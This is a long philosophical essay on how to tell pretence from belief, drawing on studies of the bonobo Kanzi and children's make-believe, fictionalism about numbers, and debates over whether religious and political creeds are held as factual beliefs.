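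Animals can't explain what they think is in a cup, so experimenters must rely on their behaviour. *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (Bastos and Krupenye, 2026) reports a study of a 43-year-old ape who could respond to spoken questions by pointing. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, pretended to pour the juice from one cup back into the jug, and asked, "Where's the juice?" Kanzi pointed to the other cup in 34 of 50 trials, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026). In a similar experiment with pretend grapes, he chose correctly in 31 of 45 trials.

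Kanzi never received a reward in these trials, so he could not have learned the answers from them. ScienceBlog's *The Bonobo Who Can Pretend* adds that an ape drawn to the cup the experimenter had handled last would have chosen the wrong one. Another experiment tested whether he believed the pretend juice was real. The experimenter set a cup of real juice beside an empty cup, pretended to fill the empty one and asked which he wanted. He chose the real juice in 14 of 18 trials.

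Two objections remain. Daniel Povinelli, a biologist quoted in Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?*, suggests that Kanzi may just have noticed which cup the researcher had left alone. The experimenters could tell this apart from pretence by pretending to empty one cup and then touching the other. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026), the psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez suggests that Kanzi may have learned to point to cups with something in them. Faced with two that looked empty, he might have chosen the one nobody had tipped out, in case it held something he couldn't see.

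The cups were transparent, which makes Gómez's explanation less likely. But the choice between real and pretend juice doesn't rule it out, because an ape who thought there might be juice in one cup would still prefer the cup in which he could see some. If Gómez is right, Kanzi acted on a possibility without believing or pretending, like Bill at the parking meter. The trials are therefore better evidence that Kanzi did not confuse pretend juice with real juice than that he was pretending.

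Smithsonian magazine's *Can Apes Play Pretend?* reports that the psychologist Michael Tomasello told the Associated Press he would need to see Kanzi himself pretend to pour water. This is reasonable, since Lillard finds that children generally pretend before they understand other people's pretence. Earlier reports of Kanzi pretending were only anecdotal, and he died in March 2025.

At 15 months, infants look longer when an actor pretends to pour into one cup and then pretends to drink from another. This may not show that they understand pretence, because, as Lillard notes, they may only expect people to pour into and drink from the same thing.

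### The monster in the box

What children say can also conflict with what they do. In an experiment by Paul Harris and colleagues (1991), which Lillard describes, children aged four and six pretended that a box contained either a monster or something pleasant, such as a puppy. When asked, they correctly said that these creatures were not real. But when the experimenters watched whether they would look inside or put a finger in, the children approached the puppy's box and avoided the monster's. An observer who relied only on this behaviour might conclude that they believed in the monster.

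The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls this kind of leak contagion, in which quarantining fails and what someone merely pretends affects her real feelings or expectations. Harris and his colleagues suggested that children may think pretend things can cross into the real world, or that thinking about a monster may make it come to mind so easily that they overestimate the chance that there is one. Adults make a similar error when they judge an event more likely after merely thinking about it. When later researchers used transparent boxes, children rarely opened them, which suggests that at least some of the behaviour with opaque boxes came from uncertainty about what was inside, which seeing an empty box removed.

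The children may also have been frightened without believing the pretence. Nichols and Stich quote a conversation between two four-year-olds who are pretending to ride a bus. When one proposes that a monster is coming, the other refuses because "it's too scary", even though he knows the monster would be part of the game. Avoiding a box is also easy, so even a slight worry could keep a child away. It would be more informative to see whether she still avoided the box when it also held a toy she badly wanted.

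Another study in Lillard's review, on memory, gives clearer evidence that pretence can turn into belief. Children performed some actions, pretended to perform others and imagined the rest. After a short break, they correctly identified 83 per cent of the real actions, 59 per cent of the pretended ones and 40 per cent of the imagined ones. Three-year-olds tended to say they had really done things they had only pretended or imagined doing. A child who makes this mistake believes what she says, although she was pretending a few minutes earlier.

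Children also learn from pretence in sensible ways. Sutherland and Friedman, in *Just Pretending Can Be Really Learning*, found that three- and four-year-olds who watched a pretend scene about an animal applied what they saw to real animals of that kind, but not to another kind. If an adult who knows about an animal makes a puppet of it eat leaves, a child has some reason to think the real animal eats leaves too.

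### Pretending with beliefs and desires alone

Nichols and Stich explain quarantining by proposing that the mind stores the pretence separately from beliefs. Langland-Hassan argues that no separate store or special attitude of imagining is necessary. On his single-attitude theory, imagining that something is so means using existing general beliefs to judge what would probably happen if it were. Pretending means using these judgements to act in ways that would be appropriate if it were so.

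At Leslie's tea party, the child believes that full cups become empty when someone overturns them. She can therefore judge that if both cups had been full, only the untouched one would be full now. This judgement does not conflict with her belief that both cups are really empty, so she does not need to quarantine it. Her beliefs also explain mirroring, because she uses the same ones about cups that she would use at a real tea party.

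Langland-Hassan's main argument is that Nichols and Stich already rely on beliefs and desires of this kind to explain why a pretender acts. If those beliefs and desires can explain pretence on their own, the separate store is redundant. He allows that the mind might contain redundant parts, and that evidence from people who have lost one ability but kept another could show that it does.

Langland-Hassan's theory has to account for pretences that depart from what the pretender would expect to happen. He recognises that someone who imagines Bob in New York yesterday and London today will usually suppose that Bob flew by plane, but may decide that he flapped his arms. Pretend duellists who mount pterodactyls are harder for him to explain than for Nichols and Stich, who can let a pretender add whatever she likes to the workspace. Langland-Hassan sets aside emotional responses to imagined things,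 so his argument does not explain such responses to the imagined monster in the box.

If the single-attitude theory is right, the three tests help an observer find out which beliefs a person has, rather than detect a special state of pretending. The girl at the tea party can ignore someone who tells her there is no tea, because she doesn't believe there is any, but she should argue with someone who says that overturned cups stay full, because she believes they don't. This would explain why pretenders take internal refutations seriously. If Nichols and Stich are right, she ignores the remark about the tea because the tea is only in the workspace. Both theories imply that she doesn't believe there is tea, so an observer can use the tests without choosing between them.

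Contagion matters more to an observer because it can change a test's result. The tests assume that a person's attitude stays the same during the examination, but a child may be pretending when the game begins, uneasy when she is left with the box, and sincerely mistaken when she remembers it later. Asking her to explain may not help much. Lillard told four- and five-year-olds about a troll called Moe, who hopped like a kangaroo but had never heard of kangaroos. Most of them said he was pretending to be a kangaroo. A child who says "I'm only pretending" may mean only that she is acting like something, so an observer still needs to see whether she looks for a real drink.

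## Numbers in mathematics

A child at a toy tea party can usually say that she is pretending. Adults adding up a bill would deny that they are pretending, but some philosophers think that talk about numbers may be make-believe too. If the number 3 exists, it has no location or age and can't make anything happen. Philosophers call such things abstract, and call people who believe in abstract mathematical objects platonists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2008) defines fictionalism as the view that mathematical sentences are about abstract objects, that no such objects exist, and that the sentences are therefore untrue. On this view, "3 is prime" is untrue for the same reason as "The tooth fairy is generous".

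Yablo claims that people who talk about numbers may never have committed themselves to the existence of numbers. Philosophers call this kind of fictionalism hermeneutic because it interprets what people already say. Revolutionary fictionalists instead think that people mean such talk literally and are mistaken. The three tests are relevant to Yablo's claim because it is about speakers, though watching mathematicians at work could not show whether numbers exist.

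### The Oracle's answer

John Burgess and Gideon Rosen begin their book *A Subject with No Object* with a fable, which Yablo quotes. A pilgrim asks the Oracle of Philosophy what sorts of things exist, and the Oracle replies that everything is concrete and nothing is abstract. In Yablo's continuation, the pilgrim goes home to a university where researchers are using models to work out which arguments are valid, and he demands that they stop. They tell him to get lost, and Yablo thinks the pilgrim would do the same in their place.

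The models are abstract structures. By the logician Alfred Tarski's standard definition, an argument is valid if and only if it has no countermodel, a structure in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. "All cats are animals, and Tom is an animal, so Tom is a cat" is invalid because there is a structure in which Tom is a dog. But if the Oracle is right, there are no structures, and therefore no countermodels. Taken literally, the definition then implies that every argument is valid, including the one about Tom, which the researchers would never conclude.

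Yablo concludes that researchers who are indifferent to whether models exist never took the definition of validity to be literally true. They use it on the assumption that there are models, and when they "find" a countermodel, they only describe what one would have to be like. Yablo rejects two other explanations of their indifference. The researchers might think that the definition is literally true whether or not models exist, but then they would have to accept that without models every argument is valid. Or they might be confident that nobody will ever discover that models don't exist, but they would still know what would follow if they were wrong.

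Yablo thinks that people treat numbers in the same way, and with good reason, because it is much easier to talk as if there were numbers than to avoid mentioning them. An astronomer can explain "the average star has 2.4 planets" by saying that the number of planets divided by the number of stars is 2.4, but that sentence mentions numbers. To avoid them, she would have to say that there are 12 planets and 5 stars, or 24 planets and 10 stars, and so on without end. Forrai, in *What Mathematicians’ Claims Mean*, gives the example of Newton's second law, which without numbers would need a separate clause for every combination of force, mass and acceleration.

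The same approach extends to pure arithmetic. On Forrai's account, "3 + 5 = 8" really means that if there are exactly three things of one kind and exactly five of another, and nothing is of both kinds, then there are exactly eight things of one kind or the other. This is a truth of logic, and it holds whatever the Oracle says about numbers.

### From indifference to make-believe

Eklund (2025), in *Is There Truth in Mathematical Fictionalism?*, debates the Oracle argument with the philosopher Daniel Kodsi. Kodsi points out that anyone the Oracle convinced would change in at least one way, since she would now answer "no" if asked whether there were numbers. Some beliefs make hardly more difference than that. For example, Kodsi is confident that the prime minister of Australia has never murdered anyone, but learning otherwise would barely affect Kodsi's own daily life.

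Impatience is no better a sign. It may come from confidence, as with the commuter who laughs at a proof that Chicago doesn't exist. In a later round of the debate with Eklund, Kodsi points out that impatience may also come from defensiveness. A theologian who preaches that the Bible is infallible may snap at someone who lists its errors because those errors matter to what he preaches.

To deal with this problem, Eklund proposes looking at speakers who share the doubt. Some philosophers suspect that there are no cups, only particles arranged in the shape of cups. Such a philosopher will still say that the cup is on the table and will be impatient with anyone who brings up the particles, but her impatience can't come from confidence that cups exist.

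This improves on the original test, but it makes the conclusion about numbers less striking. If indifference to the Oracle were enough for make-believe, people would be making believe whenever they asked for a cup. Eklund is tempted to treat the two cases alike, and does not rest his view on a comparison with fiction. His view, which he calls indifferentism, is that speakers don't care about some of what their sentences imply. For example, someone at a party says "the man drinking water is really happy" to pick out a man across the room. The speaker may believe that the glass contains water, but he doesn't care if it contains vodka, and he isn't pretending that it contains water.

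Eklund believes that numbers exist, but holds that ordinary talk about them doesn't commit anyone to their existence. On Langland-Hassan's definition, a pretender must disbelieve something she pretends. The researchers in the fable may have no opinion about whether models exist, or may believe that they do. So even if Yablo's prediction of their behaviour is correct, it is much better evidence of indifference than of make-believe. Eklund likes the thought experiment but admits that it is unclear how much it can show.

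### Russell's letter to Frege

Mathematicians take another kind of refutation very seriously. In June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who had spent more than twenty years trying to derive arithmetic from logic. One of Frege's axioms implied that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. The set of cats is not a cat, so it is not a member of itself. The set of things that are not cats is not a cat either, so it is a member of itself. Russell asked about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If it is a member of itself, it fails the condition for membership, so it is not a member. If it is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member.

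The second volume of Frege's major work was already with the printer. Frege replied to Russell within a week, accepted that Russell had found a contradiction, and said it had shaken the foundation on which he meant to build arithmetic. He then added an appendix to try to repair the axiom. Later logicians showed that the repair failed, and Frege eventually gave up the project. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo published new axioms for sets that block Russell's argument.

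The refutation test therefore gives opposite results for external and internal refutations. When the Oracle gives an external refutation by denying that there are any sets or numbers, the researchers ignore it. Frege could not ignore Russell's internal refutation, which concerned a single set. Someone who saw only the researchers' reaction might conclude that mathematicians are pretending, while someone who saw only Frege's might conclude that they believe every word.

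The second observer would be making the worse mistake, because players also take internal refutations seriously and ignore external ones. But a platonist who thought the Oracle had blundered might respond in the same way. Frege, who was a platonist, would probably have argued with the Oracle.

Mathematicians care more about contradictions than storytellers do, but this difference can be explained without appealing to belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jerrold Katz's objection that consistency matters to how good a piece of mathematics is, but not to how good a piece of fiction is. Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one book and in his leg in another, and readers enjoy both. In standard logic, however, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent arithmetic would allow someone to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. People who merely pretended that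 there were numbers, in order to count planets, would have as much reason as Frege to get rid of the contradiction.

### Whether 0 belongs to 2

Mathematicians can build stand-ins for the numbers using only sets. They usually use the empty set, ∅, which has no members, as 0. Zermelo took each later number to be the set whose only member is the number before it, while John von Neumann took each number to be the set of all the numbers before it.

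| Number | Zermelo's set | Von Neumann's set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | ∅ |
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {{∅}} | {∅, {∅}} |
| 3 | {{{∅}}} | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} |

Whether 0 belongs to 2 depends on how we construct the numbers from sets. Von Neumann and Zermelo both define 0 as the empty set, ∅, and 1 as {∅}, which differs from ∅ because it has a member. Von Neumann's 2 has both 0 and 1 as members, while Zermelo's has only 1, so 0 belongs to 2 only in von Neumann's construction. The number 2 can't be both sets. Yet both constructions give the same sums and the same primes, and nothing in arithmetic favours either. Paul Benacerraf made the example famous in 1965 and concluded that numbers are not sets at all.

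A mathematician asked the question will probably shrug, or ask which construction the questioner has in mind. No theorem of arithmetic depends on the answer. Textbooks mostly use von Neumann's sets because they extend neatly to infinite numbers, but nobody thinks Zermelo's different definition of 2 was a mistake.

Nobody knows whether the number of primes below a googolplex (1 followed by 10^100 zeros) is odd or even, but mathematicians are sure that it is one or the other. Many people would not say the same about the number of hairs on Sherlock Holmes's head. Numbers seem to be indeterminate only where a question goes beyond arithmetic, for instance by asking what members a number has.

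Yablo treats this as a resemblance between numbers and the objects in figures of speech. He holds that there is no fact about whether the positive whole numbers are Zermelo's sets. But mathematicians may shrug at the question for other reasons. If Benacerraf is right that numbers are not sets, 2 has no members, just as the Eiffel Tower has none. Structuralists think that 2 is a position in a sequence and has no features beyond its relations to the other positions. People who hold either view can believe in numbers. A mathematician who says that the answer depends on what "2" means may only be pointing out that the word's meaning is unsettled, as the meaning of "hexagonal" is when someone asks whether France is hexagonal. The example is therefore weak evidence of make-believe.

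### Axioms and surprises

The stipulation test is whether numbers have only the features that mathematicians' rules give them. The usual rules are the Peano axioms. Under these axioms, 0 is a number, every number has a successor, 0 is not the successor of any number, and no two numbers have the same successor. The last axiom, induction, is that if 0 has a property, and the successor of any number with the property also has it, then every number has it.

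Yablo claims that all the really important facts about the numbers follow from these axioms, provided that induction covers every property. Richard Dedekind's work supports this claim. He showed in 1888 that any two systems that satisfy the axioms in this strong form have the same structure, so no statement of arithmetic can be true in one and false in the other. People may still be unable to work out all the answers, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms that a machine could list is enough to prove every truth of arithmetic.

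The axioms don't settle whether 2 is the number of moons of Mars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Yablo's view is that someone who makes this claim is really saying that Mars has two moons. Whether the claim is true depends on Mars, just as the number of make-believe bears in the field depends on the number of stumps.

Rules can have consequences that surprise the people who made them, so surprising theorems are poor evidence that numbers exist independently of the rules. In chess, for example, a king and two knights can't force checkmate against a lone king. Nobody decided this, and players had to find it out. Similarly, Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770 that every positive whole number is the sum of at most four squares (7 is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1), although nobody had put this into the rules of arithmetic.

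It is more useful to watch what mathematicians do when somebody proposes a new rule. Sometimes they seem to be inventing, which Yablo compares to extending the rules of tag. A mathematician may recommend an axiom because it would let her assign a size to every set of real numbers, much as a player may recommend a rule because it would mean fewer interruptions.

At other times mathematicians seem to be trying to get something right. According to the continuum hypothesis, no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Mathematicians can neither prove nor refute it from the standard axioms. Mark Balaguer, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines that someone finds a new axiom that every mathematician finds obvious and that implies the hypothesis. He thinks they would say they had discovered that the hypothesis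 was right all along. If so, they would not be treating the axiom as a stipulation.

Like the Oracle, Balaguer's example is imaginary, so it shows only what one philosopher expects mathematicians to say. Philosophers also disagree about whether stipulation can create numbers. Platonists say it can't, but someone who thinks numbers are like chess pieces says it can, and she could make up the rules and still believe in numbers.

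### The demand for linguistic evidence

Burgess and Rosen object that nobody has shown that mathematicians speak non-literally. They complain that nominalists, who deny that abstract objects exist, have never published their interpretations in a linguistics journal with evidence that "a linguist without ulterior ontological motives might accept". They think revolutionary fictionalism is no better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burgess thinks it would be "comically immodest" of philosophers to presume that they had found a fault in mathematics, given the track records of the two subjects.

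Forrai replies that interpreting people always involves more than collecting evidence about their words. Suppose a politician promises not to raise taxes, wins the election and raises them. He may have lied, been unlucky or taken a gamble. Evidence about what he knew helps to decide between these explanations, but the interpreter needs her own understanding of politics to see which of them make sense. Similarly, a philosopher may reasonably ask how mathematicians could know anything about objects that have no effects, and may count avoiding this problem in an interpretation's favour.

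Forrai then asks what would follow if the linguistic evidence went against Yablo. A survey might find that most mathematicians have no opinion about whether numbers are fictions. Forrai answers that an interpretation need not describe what people think. Anthropologists explain the potlatch, a Pacific Northwest ceremony in which hosts give away or destroy great wealth, as a way to maintain rank, although the hosts give religious reasons. Or the survey might find that all mathematicians are convinced platonists. In that case Forrai would say that "numbers exist" is not a claim within mathematics, because mathematicians don't train to prove such claims and their journals don't publish them.

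Forrai is right that philosophical considerations can count, but his answer to the first survey gives up the part of Yablo's claim that matters to an observer. Pretending requires certain beliefs and intentions. If the interpretation need not describe mathematicians' minds, it may be a good account of mathematics without showing that any mathematician is pretending.

### Autism and arithmetic

Stanley, in *Hermeneutic Fictionalism*, argues that psychological evidence counts against the make-believe account. If doing arithmetic involves pretending, it should use the same mental capacity as make-believe play and understanding figures of speech. Stanley cites studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which autistic children showed a striking lack of make-believe play and had difficulty with non-literal language. Lane (2024), in *Distinguishing two kinds of fictionalism*, also describes autistic people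 as having difficulty with both. But many autistic children are good at arithmetic, so Stanley infers that arithmetic does not depend on the capacity that figurative language requires.

Stanley considers the reply that autistic people take arithmetic literally, while everyone else pretends, and that both groups get the same sums right. He answers that it normally matters whether someone recognises a figure of speech. If John tells Hannah that she is the sun and she takes him literally, she will respond inappropriately. If taking arithmetic literally causes no such problem, then arithmetic is not much like figurative speech. Stanley adds that when people believe they aren't pretending, we should assume they are right unless we have evidence otherwise.

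The reply implies that people who take numbers literally should be more troubled by the Oracle than people who pretend, even if both groups do equally well at sums. An experimenter could look for this difference. If there is none, saying that one group is pretending explains nothing about its behaviour.

A fictionalist could also say that arithmetic merely resembles make-believe and need not use the same capacity. Stanley objects that any two activities resemble each other in some way, so the resemblance has to be close enough to suggest that speakers are only pretending. He credits Yablo with listing similarities, but thinks many of them convince only people who already doubt that numbers exist.

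Other defenders of the make-believe account reject the premise that autistic people cannot pretend, citing studies which suggest that they can understand pretence and do pretend under certain conditions. This seems to be the best reply, because difficulty with pretend play is not the same as inability. Stanley's argument also assumes that pretending depends on a special capacity, which Langland-Hassan denies. The autism objection therefore seriously challenges one theory of how people pretend about numbers, but it does not show that nobody pretends about them.

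### Pretending without knowing it

People who do arithmetic don't feel that they are pretending. Stanley argues that if they are, they must be unable to tell, even in principle, whether they believe what they say or only make believe that it is true. The nearest precedent he finds for this is Freud's theory of repressed beliefs, and he doubts that fictionalists want to explain arithmetic in that way.

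Yablo answers that people often fail to notice that they are speaking figuratively. It takes effort to hear "that wasn't very smart" literally. Someone who says that the number of Democrats is on the rise wants her listeners to think about Democrats, not to ask which number is rising. She may also have no settled view about whether she is speaking literally. She is happy for people to take her literally if numbers exist, but if they don't, she meant only that there are more and more Democrats.

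A critic might object that a speaker who uses a metaphor must feel some distance between what she says and what the words literally mean, and that nobody feels this about "10 is the number of my toes". Yablo replies that the figurative part of the sentence is the implied "there is", not the word "number", and that speakers do know what it would be for something literally to exist. He adds that some figures of speech have no literal meaning to depart from. For example, English speakers say that someone "has a lot of smarts", although "smarts" in that sense never named anything literally.

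These replies make it plausible that people can speak non-literally without noticing. They give less support to the claim that people can pretend without noticing, since most accounts treat pretending as deliberate. Azzouni (2018), in *Pathological Pretending*, discusses a more radical answer by Bradley Armour-Garb and James Woodbridge, who don't require speakers to be aware that they are pretending. For them, pretence is part of the theory of how certain sentences get their meaning, so the theory can be correct even if speakers sincerely deny that they are pretending.

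Azzouni objects that this makes it far too easy to count something as pretence. To show why, he constructs a pretence theory of hallucination. The hallucinations are the props, and the pretence is that the things the hallucinator sees are out in space where they appear to be. The state of the hallucinator's brain makes this pretence appropriate. The theory has all the parts that Armour-Garb and Woodbridge require, but a man who hallucinates a hobbit is not pretending to see one. If they restore the requirement of awareness, they face the original complaint again.

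Azzouni allows that someone can take part in a pretence without knowing it, as the victim of an elaborate hoax does. But in such cases somebody else knows about the pretence and keeps it going, and nobody seems to do that in arithmetic.

The make-believe account may not be essential to Yablo's position. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews associates the account with his early work. Plebani (2018) quotes a formulation from 2010 on which speakers who use a sentence of applied mathematics typically assert only its concrete content, which is what it implies about concrete things. On this view, a bookkeeper who says that the number of unpaid invoices is twelve is making a claim about invoices, and she need not be pretending anything. She would correct herself if a thirteenth invoice turned up, but not if the Oracle told her that there was no such thing as the number twelve.

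## Religious creeds and political rumours

Many people seem to profess sincerely that God sees everything we do, or that politicians are holding children captive under a restaurant, yet act on these claims only some of the time. Whether such claims are true should make a great deal of difference to what people do, unlike whether numbers exist, which makes hardly any difference to what a bookkeeper should do.

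### Half-belief

In *Half-Belief*, H. H. Price (1964) describes a man who is religious mainly on Sundays. In church he inwardly assents to what he hears and feels reverence and contrition. On other days he seldom thinks to pray and does not usually forgive people who wrong him. Price thinks the man half-believes. He does not consider him a hypocrite, because the man's assent and feelings in church are real.

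For Price, a half-belief is a belief-like state that a person drops when circumstances change, even though the evidence has not. A half-belief differs from a belief held with moderate confidence. Someone who thinks a letter will probably come tomorrow keeps thinking so all day unless she learns something relevant, such as that her correspondent is ill.

Price's other examples include a man who steps into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but goes straight under it when he is about to miss a train. This example is less clear than that of the churchgoer, because a man who thought there was a very small chance that ladders bring bad luck might also put up with muddy shoes to avoid one, but not with missing a train. Price adds that the hurrying man feels no qualms, which is better evidence that he has stopped believing for the moment. An observer can avoid this ambiguity by comparing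 occasions on which acting on the claim is about equally inconvenient.

Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, distinguishes three explanations of why people act against what they profess. They may be irrational, believing both a claim and its negation. Their minds may contain separate sets of beliefs that operate at different times, which is close to Price's suggestion. Or the mental state behind what they profess may not be a belief. Thompson is wary of this last explanation because the reasoning that supports one new kind of mental state would support many more.

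People also act on claims they deny. Alogna, Bering and colleagues (2019), in *Religious Intuitions and the Nature of "Belief"*, note that atheists are reluctant to sell their souls. If acting inconsistently on their religion showed that churchgoers do not believe in God, this reluctance would seem to show that atheists believe in souls.

### Van Leeuwen's case for a separate attitude

Neil Van Leeuwen argues that much of what people call religious belief is a different attitude from ordinary belief. He calls the ordinary attitude "factual belief" and the other "religious credence". Factual belief has four marks, which Eric Schwitzgebel, in a review of *Religion as Make-Believe*, Van Leeuwen's 2023 book, illustrates with the belief that there is beer in the fridge:

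- **Involuntariness.** Someone who looks in the fridge and sees beer can't help believing that it is there.
- **No compartmentalization.** The belief guides what she does whenever it is relevant, whether she is thirsty or writing a shopping list.
- **Cognitive governance.** The belief supplies background for her other thoughts. If she imagines a beer-loving guest opening the fridge, she imagines him noticing the beer.
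- **Evidential vulnerability.** If she looks again and the beer has gone, so has the belief.

Factual beliefs govern what people imagine, but not the reverse. *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (Van Leeuwen 2014) gives the example of imagining Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat. People imagine the statue sinking because they believe that marble sinks, but they do not come to believe that the *David* is on the seabed.

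Van Leeuwen cites evidence that religious credence lacks these marks. On compartmentalization, he points to studies in which Christians were more likely to bid in a charity auction on Sundays, and Hindus played economic games more generously near a temple. On governance, he describes an experiment in which Justin Barrett and Frank Keil gave people stories about God helping several people, without saying whether he helps them all at once. The participants belonged to religions that teach that God is everywhere and all-powerful, but they tended to remember him helping one person and then the next. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala say that some humans turn into animals, yet they do not worry that their pork might be a person.

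Van Leeuwen's evidence about vulnerability is more mixed. People who expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000 gave up the idea when nothing much happened, whereas members of doomsday cults often become more committed when the predicted day passes. He also cites a study of people who left cults. In 71 per cent of cases, the final stage of doubt began with a conflict of values, for example when they learned that the guru had behaved immorally. He infers that evidence had not sustained their beliefs. But someone who believed the doctrine because she trusted the guru would have good reason to reconsider it if she learned that he was a fraud or a bully.

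Van Leeuwen (2026), in a summary of *Religion as Make-Believe*, argues that credences resist evidence because professing a creed signals membership in a group, and someone who dropped it whenever the evidence changed would be a poor member. He extends this to politics. Whether humans are changing the climate is a factual question, but people may hold an answer as a credence once it identifies them with one side.

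This would also explain why believers seem to act on their creed whenever anybody checks. Van Leeuwen compares checking to opening a fridge to see whether the light is always on. A question about someone's faith tests her membership, and that activates the credence. The refutation test carries the same risk, since a challenge can produce the defence it was meant to detect. This explanation also makes the theory harder to refute. If a critic finds a believer acting on her creed at work or in a shop, a defender of the theory may reply that something there reminded the believer of her identity.

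The stipulation test gives Van Leeuwen some support. He holds that people elaborate freely on religious ideas but not on what is in their cupboards. Ritual specialists among the Kwaio of the Solomon Islands improvise new details about the ancestors. In 1741 the preacher Jonathan Edwards told his congregation something the Bible does not say, that God was angrier with many people then living, doubtless including some of those present, than with many already in hell. But Van Leeuwen also says that credences depend on special authorities, and a congregation that accepts a detail because a learned minister announced it may think that he knows. The test depends on whether they think he could be wrong. Christians have split into rival churches over such questions, and they would have had little reason to do so if they were playing a game in which they could simply stipulate an answer.

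### Ancestors and corpses in Madagascar

Van Leeuwen relies heavily on a study of the Vezo, a fishing people of western Madagascar. The Vezo build tombs for their ancestors and offer them food and rum, but they also often see death up close. Astuti and Harris (2008), in *Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar*, asked 56 children aged 8 to 17 and 46 adults what still works after a person dies.

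Half of the participants heard about Rampy, who fell ill and died, and the story ended with his corpse. The other half heard about Rapeto, an elder with many descendants, whose family built him a tomb. Everyone then answered 14 questions about the dead man. Seven were about his body, such as whether his heart beats, and seven were about his mind, such as whether he knows his wife's name or misses his children.

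| | After the corpse story | After the tomb story |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who said that all 14 functions had stopped | 35% | 17% |
| Children who said that all 14 functions had stopped | 46% | 4% |
| Average number of functions said to have stopped, all participants | 12.1 | 9.9 |

Adults were more likely than children to say that the mind goes on working after death, so participants did not simply outgrow the idea of an afterlife as they learned about death. Astuti and Harris conclude that the Vezo have two conceptions of death, which they use on different occasions. People who wash a dead woman's body use cold water because "it can't feel anything", and they yank the tangles out of her hair. Before closing the coffin, the same people tell her children never to call her name again, as though she might hear. On this reading, the Vezo believe in the ancestors when they build tombs or interpret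 dreams, and it would be misleading to say that they believe in them at other times.

Van Leeuwen takes the results to show that a credence is inactive outside its setting. He argues that anyone who recognises only one kind of belief would have to attribute bizarre beliefs to the Vezo, such as that an ancestor can see only during a ritual.

The answers may have a simpler explanation. Astuti and Harris note that their questions left people free to think of the dead man as either a rotting corpse or a spirit. Someone who steadily believes that the body dies and the spirit survives could answer "no" when the story made her think of the corpse and "yes" when it made her think of the spirit. Participants were in fact most likely to say that the body had stopped working, less likely to say so of the mind, and least likely to say so of the spirit.

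The effect was also partial. The two stories produced a difference of about two answers in 14, and about two-thirds of the adults who heard about the corpse still said that something continued. Each person heard only one story, so the study compares groups and does not show whether any individual switched. Outside the experiment, the ancestors affect what the Vezo eat, where they build and when they travel. Vezo religion therefore looks less like the part-time religion of Price's churchgoer than Van Leeuwen's use of the study suggests.

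### Doubt, cost and confidence

The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the biologist Jerry Coyne reject Van Leeuwen's account. In *Maarten Boudry on the nature of religious beliefs* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016), Coyne summarises their thesis that religious people often believe much of their doctrine as fact, including the creation story in Genesis. Believers argue for their doctrines, make sacrifices because of them, and suffer when they begin to doubt them, whereas children at a toy tea party do not worry about whether there was tea.

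Van Leeuwen borrows an argument from Daniel Dennett to explain the sacrifices people make for their creeds. If someone threatened to kill him unless he denied that leaves grow on plants, he would deny it. He concludes that people who would rather die than deny their creed must have some special attitude to it. This is a good point about martyrs, who die for refusing to say something, but it works less well for parents who refuse medicine for a sick child because they expect prayer to heal her. These parents are relying on a prediction that prayer will work, as other parents rely on a prediction that antibiotics will.

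The dispute is partly about how many believers are of each kind. In *Beyond Fakers and Fanatics*, Van Leeuwen replied to Boudry and Coyne by contrasting people who believe nothing they profess with people who take all of it as fact. Coyne (2015), in *I'm a philosopher! I haz a paper with Maarten Boudry*, protested that he and Boudry had never divided believers this way. Van Leeuwen accepts that some people hold religious doctrines as factual beliefs, but Schwitzgebel points out that Van Leeuwen offers no systematic evidence of what proportion do.

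Schwitzgebel also thinks that ordinary uncertainty explains much of the unevenness. In one of Van Leeuwen's examples, a member of an evangelical church got a shock from a coffee maker. This person called the shock a demonic attack when in religious company, but also repaired the machine. Someone who was 75 per cent confident that a demon was responsible could sensibly do both. Similarly, a person who thinks prayer will probably work may still see a doctor.

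Schwitzgebel's other main objection concerns conflicts between creed and science. Nobody feels any strain in believing that the Earth is billions of years old while imagining that it is young. If credence were as separate from belief as imagining is, believers should feel no strain when their creed contradicts the science. He expects that most of them do feel it, and that they respond by rejecting the science, reading the scripture as metaphor or becoming unsure. He admits that this is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by asking believers. A guest at a Passover meal who recites that God spared the firstborn, and cheerfully agrees afterwards that it never happened, would fit Van Leeuwen's account.

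Van Leeuwen illustrates a creed that does not govern other thinking with the case of Marcus Ross, who professed to believe that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old but earned a doctorate in geoscience with a dissertation on marine reptiles that died out 65 million years ago. The mismatch shows that Ross did not treat both claims as fact, but it does not show which one he disbelieved. He may have written the dissertation on a supposition he rejected, as an atheist might write a good essay on what follows from the doctrine of original sin.

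The philosopher Neil Levy thinks that differences in what people believe explain more than differences in attitude. His paper *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* surveys evidence that people also apply many non-religious beliefs only in some contexts, and that religious beliefs often guide behaviour more widely than Van Leeuwen allows. Levy suggests that people shift between ideas according to how easily and intuitively those ideas come to mind. Van Leeuwen rejects this explanation in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*.

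Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, adds that some beliefs are hard to act on because they are vague or complicated. A pirate's map that says "30 paces from the big palm tree" is still a map, though a poor one. Many people believe the theory of evolution and would think less of a politician for rejecting it, yet they fail to notice when a claim about viruses conflicts with it. We would not say they are only pretending to accept evolution.

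### Creeds that people only partly grasp

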